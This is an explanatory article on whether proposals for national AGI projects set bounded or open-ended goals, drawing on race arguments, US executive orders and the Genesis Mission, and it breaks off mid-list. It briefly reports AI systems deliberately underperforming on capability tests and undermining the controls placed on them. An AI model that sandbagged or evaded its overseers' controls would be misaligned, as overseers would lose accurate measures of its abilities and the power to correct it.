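# Open-ended mandates to win in proposals for national AGI projects

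## What is a national AGI project, and when is its mandate open-ended?

A national AGI project is an effort, led or directed by a state, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something more capable. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it in nearly the same words in its glossary. Interest in such projects grew in 2024, when a commission that advises the US Congress recommended one modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

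Any such project needs a mandate, which is the purpose and authority that a government gives it in a law, an order or a charter. The mandate may set a bounded objective, which is a stated result that someone can check and that ends the task. It may instead set an open-ended objective, such as staying ahead of a rival, which has no point of completion.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order for federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. A federal "Super Intelligence" programme may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence.

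Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or society intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for other parties too, including users and particular communities, and in a state project the government is another. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine the controls on them to pursue their own goals.

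Much of the case for a race rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overcome all rivals. A decisive military advantage is the military form of such a lead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race but reconstruct the argument for one. In that argument, the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, no state can tolerate a rival having one, and so the US must get there first. They argue that the first step holds only if the jump in military capability is very fast, since rivals could match a gradual one, and only if it defeats nuclear deterrence.

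### The forms a project could take

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions three ways the US might set up a national AGI project: nationalise the existing developers, found a separate government project, or form a public-private partnership. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They consider a national project unacceptably dangerous, but their list of options does not depend on that view.

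In a nationalised laboratory, the state owns the work and appoints the people who run it. In a funded public-private programme, it pays and sets milestones, while companies keep their staff and property. In a third, looser form, an office owns nothing but directs private companies through permits, contracts and access to secure facilities. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a staircase from a free market to state ownership. Governments first demand visibility through reporting and tests. Next they require permission for some training runs and releases. Then they draw companies into classified development and direct part of their capacity. Formal nationalisation comes last. The article places the US of mid-2026 partway up, still far from formal nationalisation. It uses the term "state steering" for China, because Beijing can shape private firms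 without taking them over.

A project's form affects how its mandate could end. A laboratory can close when its work is done, but an office that directs companies has no single piece of work to finish, and the companies will go on competing for customers whatever it decides. The form can also change midway. Barnett and Scher consider a project that starts as a partnership to maintain an American lead and comes under full state control once the government wants a decisive strategic advantage, so that its purpose grows along with its powers.

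### Three levels of goal

People who argue about "the goal" of a national project often confuse three things. The state's aim is what the government wants from the project as a whole, such as safety from attack or coercion. The project's mandate is what the government tells the organisation to do. The AI system's objective is what the finished system actually pursues, given its training and instructions.

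One of these levels can be open-ended when another is not. Apollo, the American Moon programme, was part of an open-ended contest with the Soviet Union, but one successful flight could fulfil its mandate. Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction for AI, arguing that a government may want a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. An open-ended mandate also does not determine the third level, since an agency ordered to stay ahead of China for ever could still build a system that only answers the question it is given.

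The third level is separate because two parties can agree that America should be secure and still disagree about what its AI systems should refuse to do. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported lawful national-security work but ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly pushed back in early 2026. The Cairo Review interprets this as a dispute over whether the developer or the state sets a model's limits.

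So an inference from one level to another needs its own argument. For example, "The government wants to win, therefore its AI will seek power" may be sound, but it leaves out the mandate, the training and everything the engineers do in between.

### Four questions to ask of a mandate

Four questions help distinguish a bounded mandate from an open-ended one. Does the mandate name a result? Can someone verify that the project has reached it? Does success depend on what rivals do? What happens after the project succeeds? These questions were devised for this reference and are not an established test.

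| | Moon landing by a set date | Twelve-month lead over China | "Win the AI race" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a result? | Yes | Yes, given a yardstick | No |
| Verifiable? | Yes | Partly | No, there is nothing to check |
| Depends on rivals? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Afterwards? | The task ends; more flights need a new decision | The project must hold the lead, unless the mandate has an end date | Unstated |

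The Moon landing is a simple example of how a state's aim can differ from a project's mandate. A Soviet landing a month earlier would have badly set back the state's aim without changing the mandate.

A twelve-month lead is harder to measure, but analysts can estimate a lead in months when they can test both sides' models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, which merges 39 benchmarks into one scale of capability. On that scale, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Analysts often cannot make such a comparison when the two sides are hostile governments. Barnett and Scher point out that a developer, or the model itself, may deliberately underperform on tests, that a developer can lock abilities behind a password, and that nobody knows how to establish the upper limit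 of what a model can do. Some projects may also be entirely secret, and a government that cannot rule out a hidden rival always has a reason to think its lead is too small.

"Win the AI race" is a real political goal. In July 2025 Trump declared that America was going to win it, and Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the contest as having "no clear prize or finish line". His administration's AI Action Plan compared it to the space race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the comparison fails because the space race had a finish line, a flag on the Moon, while military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* similarly complains that Washington treats the contest as if it had one finish line and one victor.

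The law professors Arbel and Tokson also conclude that a lasting military win would mean permanently disabling the competitor, whether by conquering it, by destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it from then on, or by threatening annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. These are at least definite outcomes, but Arbel and Tokson accept that policymakers may not have thought that far ahead, and they ask anyone who does intend such an outcome to say so publicly.

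"Build AGI" could be a goal with a clear end point, like the Moon landing, but it is hard to verify that it has been met. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test. It gives ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence a weight of 10% each and defines AGI as a score of 100%, the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A legislature could write that definition into a statute as the project's end point.

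A mandate that used the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues would have to choose it over others, however. They call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost" and mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft once considered a different criterion, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They also concede that other weightings would be reasonable, and that a system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects their definition because it holds that human cognition is not general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more favorable, but says the definition does not specify whether a performance that depends on prompting should count. A mandate to build AGI is bounded only if it also specifies which definition applies and who decides whether a system meets it.

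A mandate can pass all four questions and still be a terrible idea. Barnett and Scher suggest that a project might be much safer if it aimed at one specific strategic capability instead of building superintelligence and then looking for an advantage, because it could keep its AI systems less capable. One capability they raise is the power to destroy nuclear and AI arsenals. An order to use that power would be bounded, but carrying it out would be an act of war.

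### Threshold, maximising and relative goals

To state the difference between the examples exactly, let x be the capability of the project's AI on some agreed scale, y the rival's capability on the same scale, and V the value of the outcome under a given goal.

- Threshold goal: V = 1 once x reaches a set level k, otherwise 0.
- Maximising goal: V = x.
- Relative goal: V = x − y.

In this example, k is 100. The project has reached 100 and stops there, while the rival is at 80 and gains 10 points a year.

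| Year | Own x | Rival's y | Threshold V | Maximising V | Relative V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 1 | 100 | −10 |

Under the threshold goal, nothing has gone wrong by year 3. Under the maximising goal, the project loses nothing by not improving its AI system, although every further point would have been a gain. Under the relative goal, the project loses 10 points of value a year even though its AI system is as good as it was at the start.

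To keep its margin of 20, the project would have to reach 110, 120 and then 130. If the project and its rival both double their pace to 20 points a year, their scores after three years are 160 and 140, and the margin is still 20. The yearly change in V equals the project's gain minus the rival's gain, so V falls in any year when the rival gains and the project does not.

The pure relative goal has no stopping point, even if the rival halts at 80, because every point added to x still raises x − y. A goal of holding a fixed margin is milder. It sets V = 1 while x − y is at least m, and V = 0 otherwise. With m at 20, the project can stop as soon as the rival does. The twelve-month lead is a fixed-margin goal measured in time.

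A lead in time can be measured forward or backward, and the results can differ. The forward measure is how long the rival would need to reach the project's present level. In the table, this is 24 months in year 0, 12 months in year 1 and zero in year 2. The backward measure is how long ago the project passed the rival's present level. If the project had also been gaining 10 points a year before it stopped, this measure would stay at 24 months until the rival drew level. If a mandate doesn't specify which measure to use, the project could report a comfortable lead until the rival caught up.

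The model so far treats the two sides' progress as independent, which overstates the leader's advantage. If the rival also gains six of every ten points the leader gains, a gain of 10 widens the margin by only 4. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods; Arbel and Tokson observe that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. They acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the advantage rests on factories and craft knowledge that are hard to copy.

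The case for racing is stronger if progress compounds, with AI systems improving their successors. If the project grew 50% a year, it would go from 100 to 150 to 225 in two years while its rival went from 80 to 100, and its lead would grow from 20 to 125. Arbel and Tokson doubt that returns would stay exponential. If they did not, Arbel and Tokson argue, rivals would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

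A goal can depend on a rival and still have an end. For example, "reach k before the rival does" ends as soon as either side reaches k. A state can also improve x − y by lowering y instead of raising x, either through sabotage or through an agreement that slows both sides.

Barnett and Scher think a racing government is probably aiming for a decisive strategic advantage. In the notation above, this is a lead D so wide that the rival can never recover, with V = 1 once x − y reaches D. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the size of this lead depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. D therefore rises with every weapon or defence that someone else might yet invent, and the project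 would have to estimate it without inside knowledge of its rivals, who have strong reasons to conceal their capabilities.

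## What do the American proposals say winning would mean?

Much of the American case for a race to AGI or superintelligence rests on four texts from 2024 and 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a book-length essay in June 2024. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that October. The commission that advises Congress on China issued its recommendation in November. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI published a plan for a government project in April 2025.

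The four texts differ on whether winning means getting a capability, holding a lead or making the rival concede. The technology has also advanced. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, reported insiders' estimates that AI had written up to half of their laboratories' code by February 2025. Less than a year later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put AI's share of the programming at Anthropic at 90%.

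### A capability to acquire

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress, as its top recommendation, to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, 2024). The commission can only advise. Its legal task, according to the letter that opens its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), is to monitor, investigate and report on what trade with China means for national security.

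This part of the recommendation names a result, because acquiring something is an event, but the definition of that result is less clear. The commission describes AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains, and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched a competent lawyer, engineer and chemist but never beat the best people in those fields would meet the first half of the definition but not the second, which is closer to a definition of superintelligence. The recommendation doesn't include a test for AGI or assign anyone to apply one.

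One provision would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. A second would have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items that the AI industry needs. DX is the higher of two priority ratings in the US system for defence orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and commercial ones. The project would therefore have a strong claim on scarce chips and electrical equipment.

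The commission wants the contracts to proceed at a pace and scale that suit "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". Progress in China can end that leadership at any time, so a project could acquire AGI and still have to work to keep the United States ahead. The recommendation sets no end date for the contracts or the priority rating. It also has no safety condition, so it would not require the project to slow down or report to Congress if its staff could not control what they were building.

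The commission's AGI recommendation has no specific targets or roadmap, though the commission was familiar with both. In the same chapter, it describes Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that set targets for Chinese firms' share of their home market: 80% for electric vehicles and batteries, 70% for industrial robots and 40% for phone chips. It cites a newspaper's claim that China had met or exceeded 86% of the plan's targets. It also asks the White House science office to draw up a supply-chain roadmap for quantum technology.

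In February 2025, Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, and described the aim as being the first to achieve AGI. The race would then be over once either country achieved AGI, whereas the recommendation's own word, "leadership", would give the project no end point.

### A lead to keep, and to spend

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner treats winning mainly as a lead in time. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, which would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then give as large an advantage as the 20 to 30 year lead that the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and he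 puts Iraqi deaths at 20,000 to 50,000.

He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the losing side. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI systems improved their successors fast enough.

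He then argues that China could take the lead. In 2024 he rated Chinese models as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories. But he expected Beijing to make adequate chips on an older process, to build power plants faster than the US, and to steal the key algorithms or a finished model. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that always obey, which would remove the threat of coups and revolts. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he thinks its record makes the risk too great.

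The last part of the argument is about safety. With a lead of only two months, the US would have to rush through the most dangerous period of AI development. With a lead of two years, it could "cash in" some of it, for example by pausing for six months to check that its systems were safe, or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty with China fanciful because either side could gain so much by breaking it, so he is left with the lead as the main source of safety, and perhaps the only one.

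The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If China keeps its pace, a six-month pause cuts a 24-month lead to 18 months, but turns a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. Officials would also need to know the smallest lead that is enough, and he doesn't give one. They could take the pause if 18 months is enough, but he also argues that a few months could decide a war, which gives others a reason to object to every month of a pause.

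Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a choice between delay and speed in *IV. The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on a government effort. The alignment tests look ambiguous and a three-month delay would give more confidence, but then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He offers no rule for this case. He wants a serious chain of command, suggests Senate confirmation for the key officials, and compares the work to fighting a war.

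That chapter is mainly a forecast. Aschenbrenner expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government. The closest he comes to a mandate is a list of what the project's leaders will have to do: build AGI quickly, keep it under control, and develop whatever technologies are necessary to "stay ahead of adversaries". Unlike building AGI, staying ahead is a task with no end point.

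In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later checked the forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the security response that Aschenbrenner had expected. Dubach also thinks that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems weakens Aschenbrenner's case for optimism about safety. Spending a lead on safety helps only if researchers can use the extra months to solve the problem.

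Harris and Harris also want a lead, but attach more conditions. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They begin their section on the project's objective by arguing that a data centre for superintelligence would use too much power to hide, so China would know about it from the beginning, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project. They conclude that the US can succeed only if it manages to "establish and maintain a substantial lead".

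The American proposals argue that a lead over China matters whichever danger a reader fears most. If the danger is a weapon, the country that comes second may be unable to defend itself. If it is loss of control over AI, a longer lead gives researchers more time to learn how to control it. If it is tyranny, a Chinese superintelligence would answer to Xi Jinping, while an American project could at least have checks and public oversight.

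Harris and Harris would have the US get the lead by delaying China's progress, securing its own laboratories against theft, and doing research towards a superintelligence that people can control. The laboratories would have to be secured before the research could go ahead. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that the Chinese government may benefit from American advances before the US government does. They say the US has no real lead until that changes.

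The American proposals do not specify how large a "substantial" lead is. They also call for the US to "sustain and extend" that lead by any means necessary, so the project would have to keep advancing even if China stopped.

But their plan would let the people in charge halt development after evidence of a serious security breach, after technical findings that superintelligence would be too hard to control under current conditions, or when oversight is at serious risk of failing. Until researchers can solve the control problem, Harris and Harris want the project to favour the narrowest tools that would give the US a lasting advantage. One is an AI-powered "denial capability" that would help stabilise the international situation. They redacted the details before publication. They also think that better intelligence on China could give the US the option of not building superintelligence at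 all.

All of these are reasons for the project to pause or turn back, and none would show that it had won. Harris and Harris leave open which decisions would need independent approval and from how many people. Their funding advice would also remove an existing check, the annual budget, which is a crude stopping condition but does force a project to ask Congress for money each year. They recommend "no-year" funding, which stays available after the fiscal year ends, because budget disputes could otherwise freeze the work. They acknowledge that Congress gives up some of its power when it grants such funding.

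### A bargain the rival accepts

Aschenbrenner describes a possible end to the race. He says that once it is clear the US will win decisively, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would get a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee that the US would not interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. When the danger had passed, companies would go back to civilian work, and military uses would stay with the government.

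Amodei proposes a similar bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but from a different starting point. He expects AI to improve health almost by default, but sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. AI does propaganda and surveillance well, and both are useful to autocrats. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms.

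His "current guess" at how to do this is an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use this lead to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually the remaining adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to give up the contest and take the same offer.

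Amodei describes the coalition's goal as a "clear advantage (even just a temporary one)", but he also hopes that democracies could make the advantage durable and create an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A mandate to gain a temporary advantage could end once the government had used it to get an agreement, while a mandate to keep a durable one would be permanent. Amodei was not drafting a mandate, however. He wants private companies and democratic governments to cooperate closely, and does not call for a state laboratory. He also warns that the strategy would be very difficult to carry out.

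It would be easier to see that a bargain had been signed than to know whether it had ended the race. China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country strong enough to break it, and the US would have to know that no secret project had survived. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They would accept only agreements that technology can verify, such as with tamper-proof monitoring built into chips, and they think this is years away. Aschenbrenner models the settlement on the nuclear non-proliferation system, which he says ultimately rests on American military power. If so, the US would have to keep its lead even after the deal.

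In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its social and political systems were mature enough to use it. The same doubt applies to his coalition, since he had said in 2024 that its members would need to make extraordinarily wise decisions about threats and rewards. *Current Affairs* attacked the coalition strategy for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objected to his supplying AI to an American military it considered to be under imperialist command.

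### The proposals against the four questions

The four texts were not written as statutes, so the table applies the questions to the goals that each one describes.

| Proposal | Names a result? | Verifiable? | Depends on rivals? | Afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Yes, acquiring AGI, but also "leadership" | Partly; the definition has two levels and no test | Acquiring AGI does not; leadership does | Unstated |
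| Situational Awareness | Partly; a lead of about two years, then a deal | The deal is; the lead is hard to measure | Yes | The US enforces the settlement; companies resume civilian work |
| Amodei | Partly; adversaries accept the coalition's offer | The acceptance is; a "clear advantage" has no measure | Yes | Democracies may keep a durable advantage |
| Harris and Harris | No; the "substantial lead" has no size | No, though the grounds for halting are partly checkable | Yes | The US maintains and extends the lead |

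Only the commission names a result that a project could reach whatever China did, and it then ties the project's contracts to leadership.

### Why leave the goal open?

There is a good case for an open goal, because the strength a country needs in a military contest depends on its rival's strength. In 1990, Iraq would have met a fixed goal of having one of the world's five largest armies, but it still lost the Gulf War because the outcome depended on the coalition's forces. A US project that closed after reaching a fixed level of capability could leave the country just as exposed if China went on to reach twice that level.

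The technology is also hard to specify in advance. Seven months after Aschenbrenner placed Chinese models in the second tier, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's best available model on many benchmarks, as Harris and Harris note. A mid-2024 law requiring a project to beat China's best model by a set score would soon have needed rewriting. Aschenbrenner expects the situation to change from week to week during the decisive year, with even the problems unclear beforehand. Harris and Harris want the project to use new intelligence about rivals when choosing which capabilities to develop next.

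Finally, a country has to keep its margin after gaining it. Aschenbrenner contrasts AI with nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left the US and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. He thinks that with AI a lead of a few months might be decisive, and one secret crash programme could overturn the balance. A winner that disbanded its project would give its rivals a reason to start such a programme. It would also have to keep guarding its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a rival that stole them would catch up at once.

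These are strong arguments against a fixed technical target, but much weaker ones against limits on a project's authority. Congress could tell a project to stay a year ahead of China and still have the project's powers expire every two years unless legislators voted to renew them. The technical goal would change as China advanced, but the project would regularly have to justify its existence.

### Does winning have a finish line?

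Many critics say it does not. Arbel and Tokson find no lasting military victory short of permanently disabling the competitor. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, warned that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly, although no one knows where the finish line is. She prefers a comparison with the space race, which she remembers for the diplomacy that turned a rivalry into a set of rules.

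Others ask who benefits from the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and several co-authors to describe how technology companies have promoted the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese global dominance. According to The Wire China, companies have used the same framing to ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data.

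An undefined goal helps this kind of lobbying because a company can present almost any request as a way to help America win. The goal's meaning can also change without anyone announcing it. The Wire China contrasts the Biden administration, which reportedly wanted to beat China to AGI, with a Trump administration that has put more weight on the global dominance of American AI products. Both administrations described their efforts as a race with China.

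None of this proves that there is no race. China is developing advanced AI, and its progress matters to American security whether or not American companies profit from saying so. Axios went further in July 2025 and called the race "more a convenient fiction" than a conflict whose outcome matters. It argued that innovations spread quickly and that America's allies would never switch to Chinese suppliers. If innovations do spread quickly, a large lead would be hard to keep. But if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive, even a brief lead could matter.

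Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who works on AI safety, makes a different objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a direct reply to Amodei. He accepts that the race has a clear finish line, which is AGI, but thinks nobody should cross it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because he expects developers to build AGI before they know how to control it, and both sides to lose as a result.

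A reader's comment below Tegmark's essay helps to explain why he and Amodei disagree about whether to race, even if they fear dictatorship equally. The probability of permanent authoritarian rule is the probability that people keep control of AI, multiplied by the probability of such rule if they do. Suppose, for illustration, that both men put the second probability at 60%. Someone who is 90% confident that people will keep control then sees a 54% risk of permanent authoritarian rule and a 10% risk of losing control, so beating the autocrats looks urgent. Someone who is only 20% confident sees risks of 12% and 80%, so speeding up looks reckless.

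Aschenbrenner answers this kind of objection by arguing that a lead would allow time to solve the control problem. Harris and Harris concede more, accepting that superintelligence may be uncontrollable and that pressing on without the right tools could create more problems than it solves. The narrow tools they prefer are close to Tegmark's alternative, "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. But they would use such tools to gain an advantage over China, while he hopes that the US and China will both adopt safety standards out of self-interest.

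In a later post, Tegmark described a camp within the AI safety community that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own company or group to build it. This is a reason to enter the race, but it includes no criterion a government could use to decide when the race is over.

The proponents' best answer to that question is the bargain. Aschenbrenner and Amodei can say that the US or its coalition will have won when its adversaries decide that they cannot catch up and accept an offer. That event would be recognisable and wouldn't require conquest. But a national project could not bring it about through its own technical work. Beijing could still refuse the offer and keep trying to catch up, however capable the project's AI became, and the project would then have to carry on.

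## What mission has the US government actually set?

As of December 2026 the US government has no national AGI project. It has declared a race for dominance in AI, started a large scientific programme that uses AI, agreed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, and set up a task force that must report early in 2027. The statements about the race are open-ended, but officials have mostly assigned specific tasks with deadlines.

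Much of this comes from executive orders, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes as directives from the president to officials in the executive branch. The next president can revoke them, so they are a less durable basis for a long project than a statute.

### Dominance without an end point

The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), opens with a statement by Trump that the US must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". An official could argue that the US had achieved dominance by some date, but maintaining it is a permanent task. "Unchallenged" is a harder standard still, because China could deny the US that status just by continuing to compete, however far behind it was.

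The rest of the plan is mostly a list of jobs for federal agencies. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. Agencies are to speed up permits for data centres, help companies export American AI to allies, test advanced models for national security risks, and fund research into controlling AI systems. They could finish many of these jobs without ending the race, because the plan defines victory only as dominance.

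The government now repeats the plan's reasoning on si.gov. According to the home page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security rewards. Analysts could compare two countries' ecosystems by chips, users or revenue, but the leader might depend on the measure and could change the following year.

The headline on the same page is that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and "We intend to win it". Further down, the page quotes Trump calling the United States "the Leader in SI". If the US already leads and the race is still on, winning must require more than leading, but the page doesn't explain what else it requires.

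Trump has also cited dominance as a reason for quite different policies. His order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) links American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains" and directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Six months later, he invoked AI dominance again in an order that expanded the federal government's role in testing AI models. Because the goal can support both removing rules and adding checks, it gives officials little help in choosing between them.

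### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order's preamble compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, as the US-China commission had done for its AGI programme a year earlier. But the mission has a different purpose from the commission's programme. The Department of Energy is to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, where researchers and AI agents can test hypotheses and automate experiments. The si.gov page describes the mission as an AI-for-science initiative that brings together 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the department's national laboratories.

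The text of the order, which Ballotpedia reproduces, has a series of deadlines:

| Deadline | Task for the secretary of energy |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Propose at least 20 scientific and technological challenges of national importance |
| 90 days | Identify the available computing resources |
| 120 days | Identify the first datasets and models |
| 240 days | Review the capacity for robotic laboratories |
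| 270 days (21 August 2026) | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |

The challenges had to cover six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The department announced 26 of them in February 2026, including delivering fusion energy faster and discovering new quantum algorithms.

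The secretary must also report to the president every year on the state of the platform, who uses it and what research it has produced. Anyone with access can check whether the platform works, but the department's broader aim, to double the productivity of American research within a decade, is harder to verify. Counting papers, patents or discoveries would each give a different figure, and AI could double the number of papers without researchers learning twice as much.

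None of these results, such as a working fusion design, depends on what China does. Still, the preamble describes the mission as part of a race for technological dominance. The secretary also updates the list of challenges every year, so the mission can continue after any one challenge ends, which makes it more like a permanent research agency than like Apollo. A later government that wanted an AGI project could find much of the equipment already in place, but it would have to give the mission a new purpose.

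### Testing models, and withdrawing them

The government has more direct ways to influence AI companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may receive them before the public does.

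The framework is voluntary, and under the order, that section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign at the last minute, would have given the government a larger role in vetting AI systems.

This comes closer than any other official text to the kind of threshold a bounded mandate needs, because it provides for a capability level and names the official who decides whether a model has reached it. But reaching that level leads to a government examination and does not require the developer to pause. Outsiders also cannot check the level, because the tests are classified.

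Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The order did not prevent this, because its disclaimer covers only its own section on frontier models and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

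The government can take a frontier model out of use for weeks, but that power differs from a stopping condition, which is a rule set in advance for when officials should withdraw a model and when they should let it return. The Cairo Review described a staircase from free market to state ownership. The June framework belongs on the first step, visibility, and the action against Anthropic belongs on the second, permission.

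### A new name for AI

The order of 29 September 2026 renamed AI "Super Intelligence" but did not start a project to build superintelligence. It kept the legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, such as a program that forecasts crop yields.

Trump had let his social media followers choose between "superior intelligence" and "super intelligence", and Stanciuc reported that 65% preferred "super intelligence". The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the statutory one. The new definition could eventually matter more than the name, because limiting it to very capable systems would change what a federal "Super Intelligence"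 programme can be.

Until then, official statements are easy to misread. On 3 October, Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quoted Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that a new task force's job was to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence". Given that this was four days after the order, he probably meant AI, since a country can hardly stay ahead in a technology that nobody has announced. Theaim is therefore probably not an admission that the US is racing to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

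### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the renaming order. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of checks for companies that train frontier models:

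- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks other systems;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
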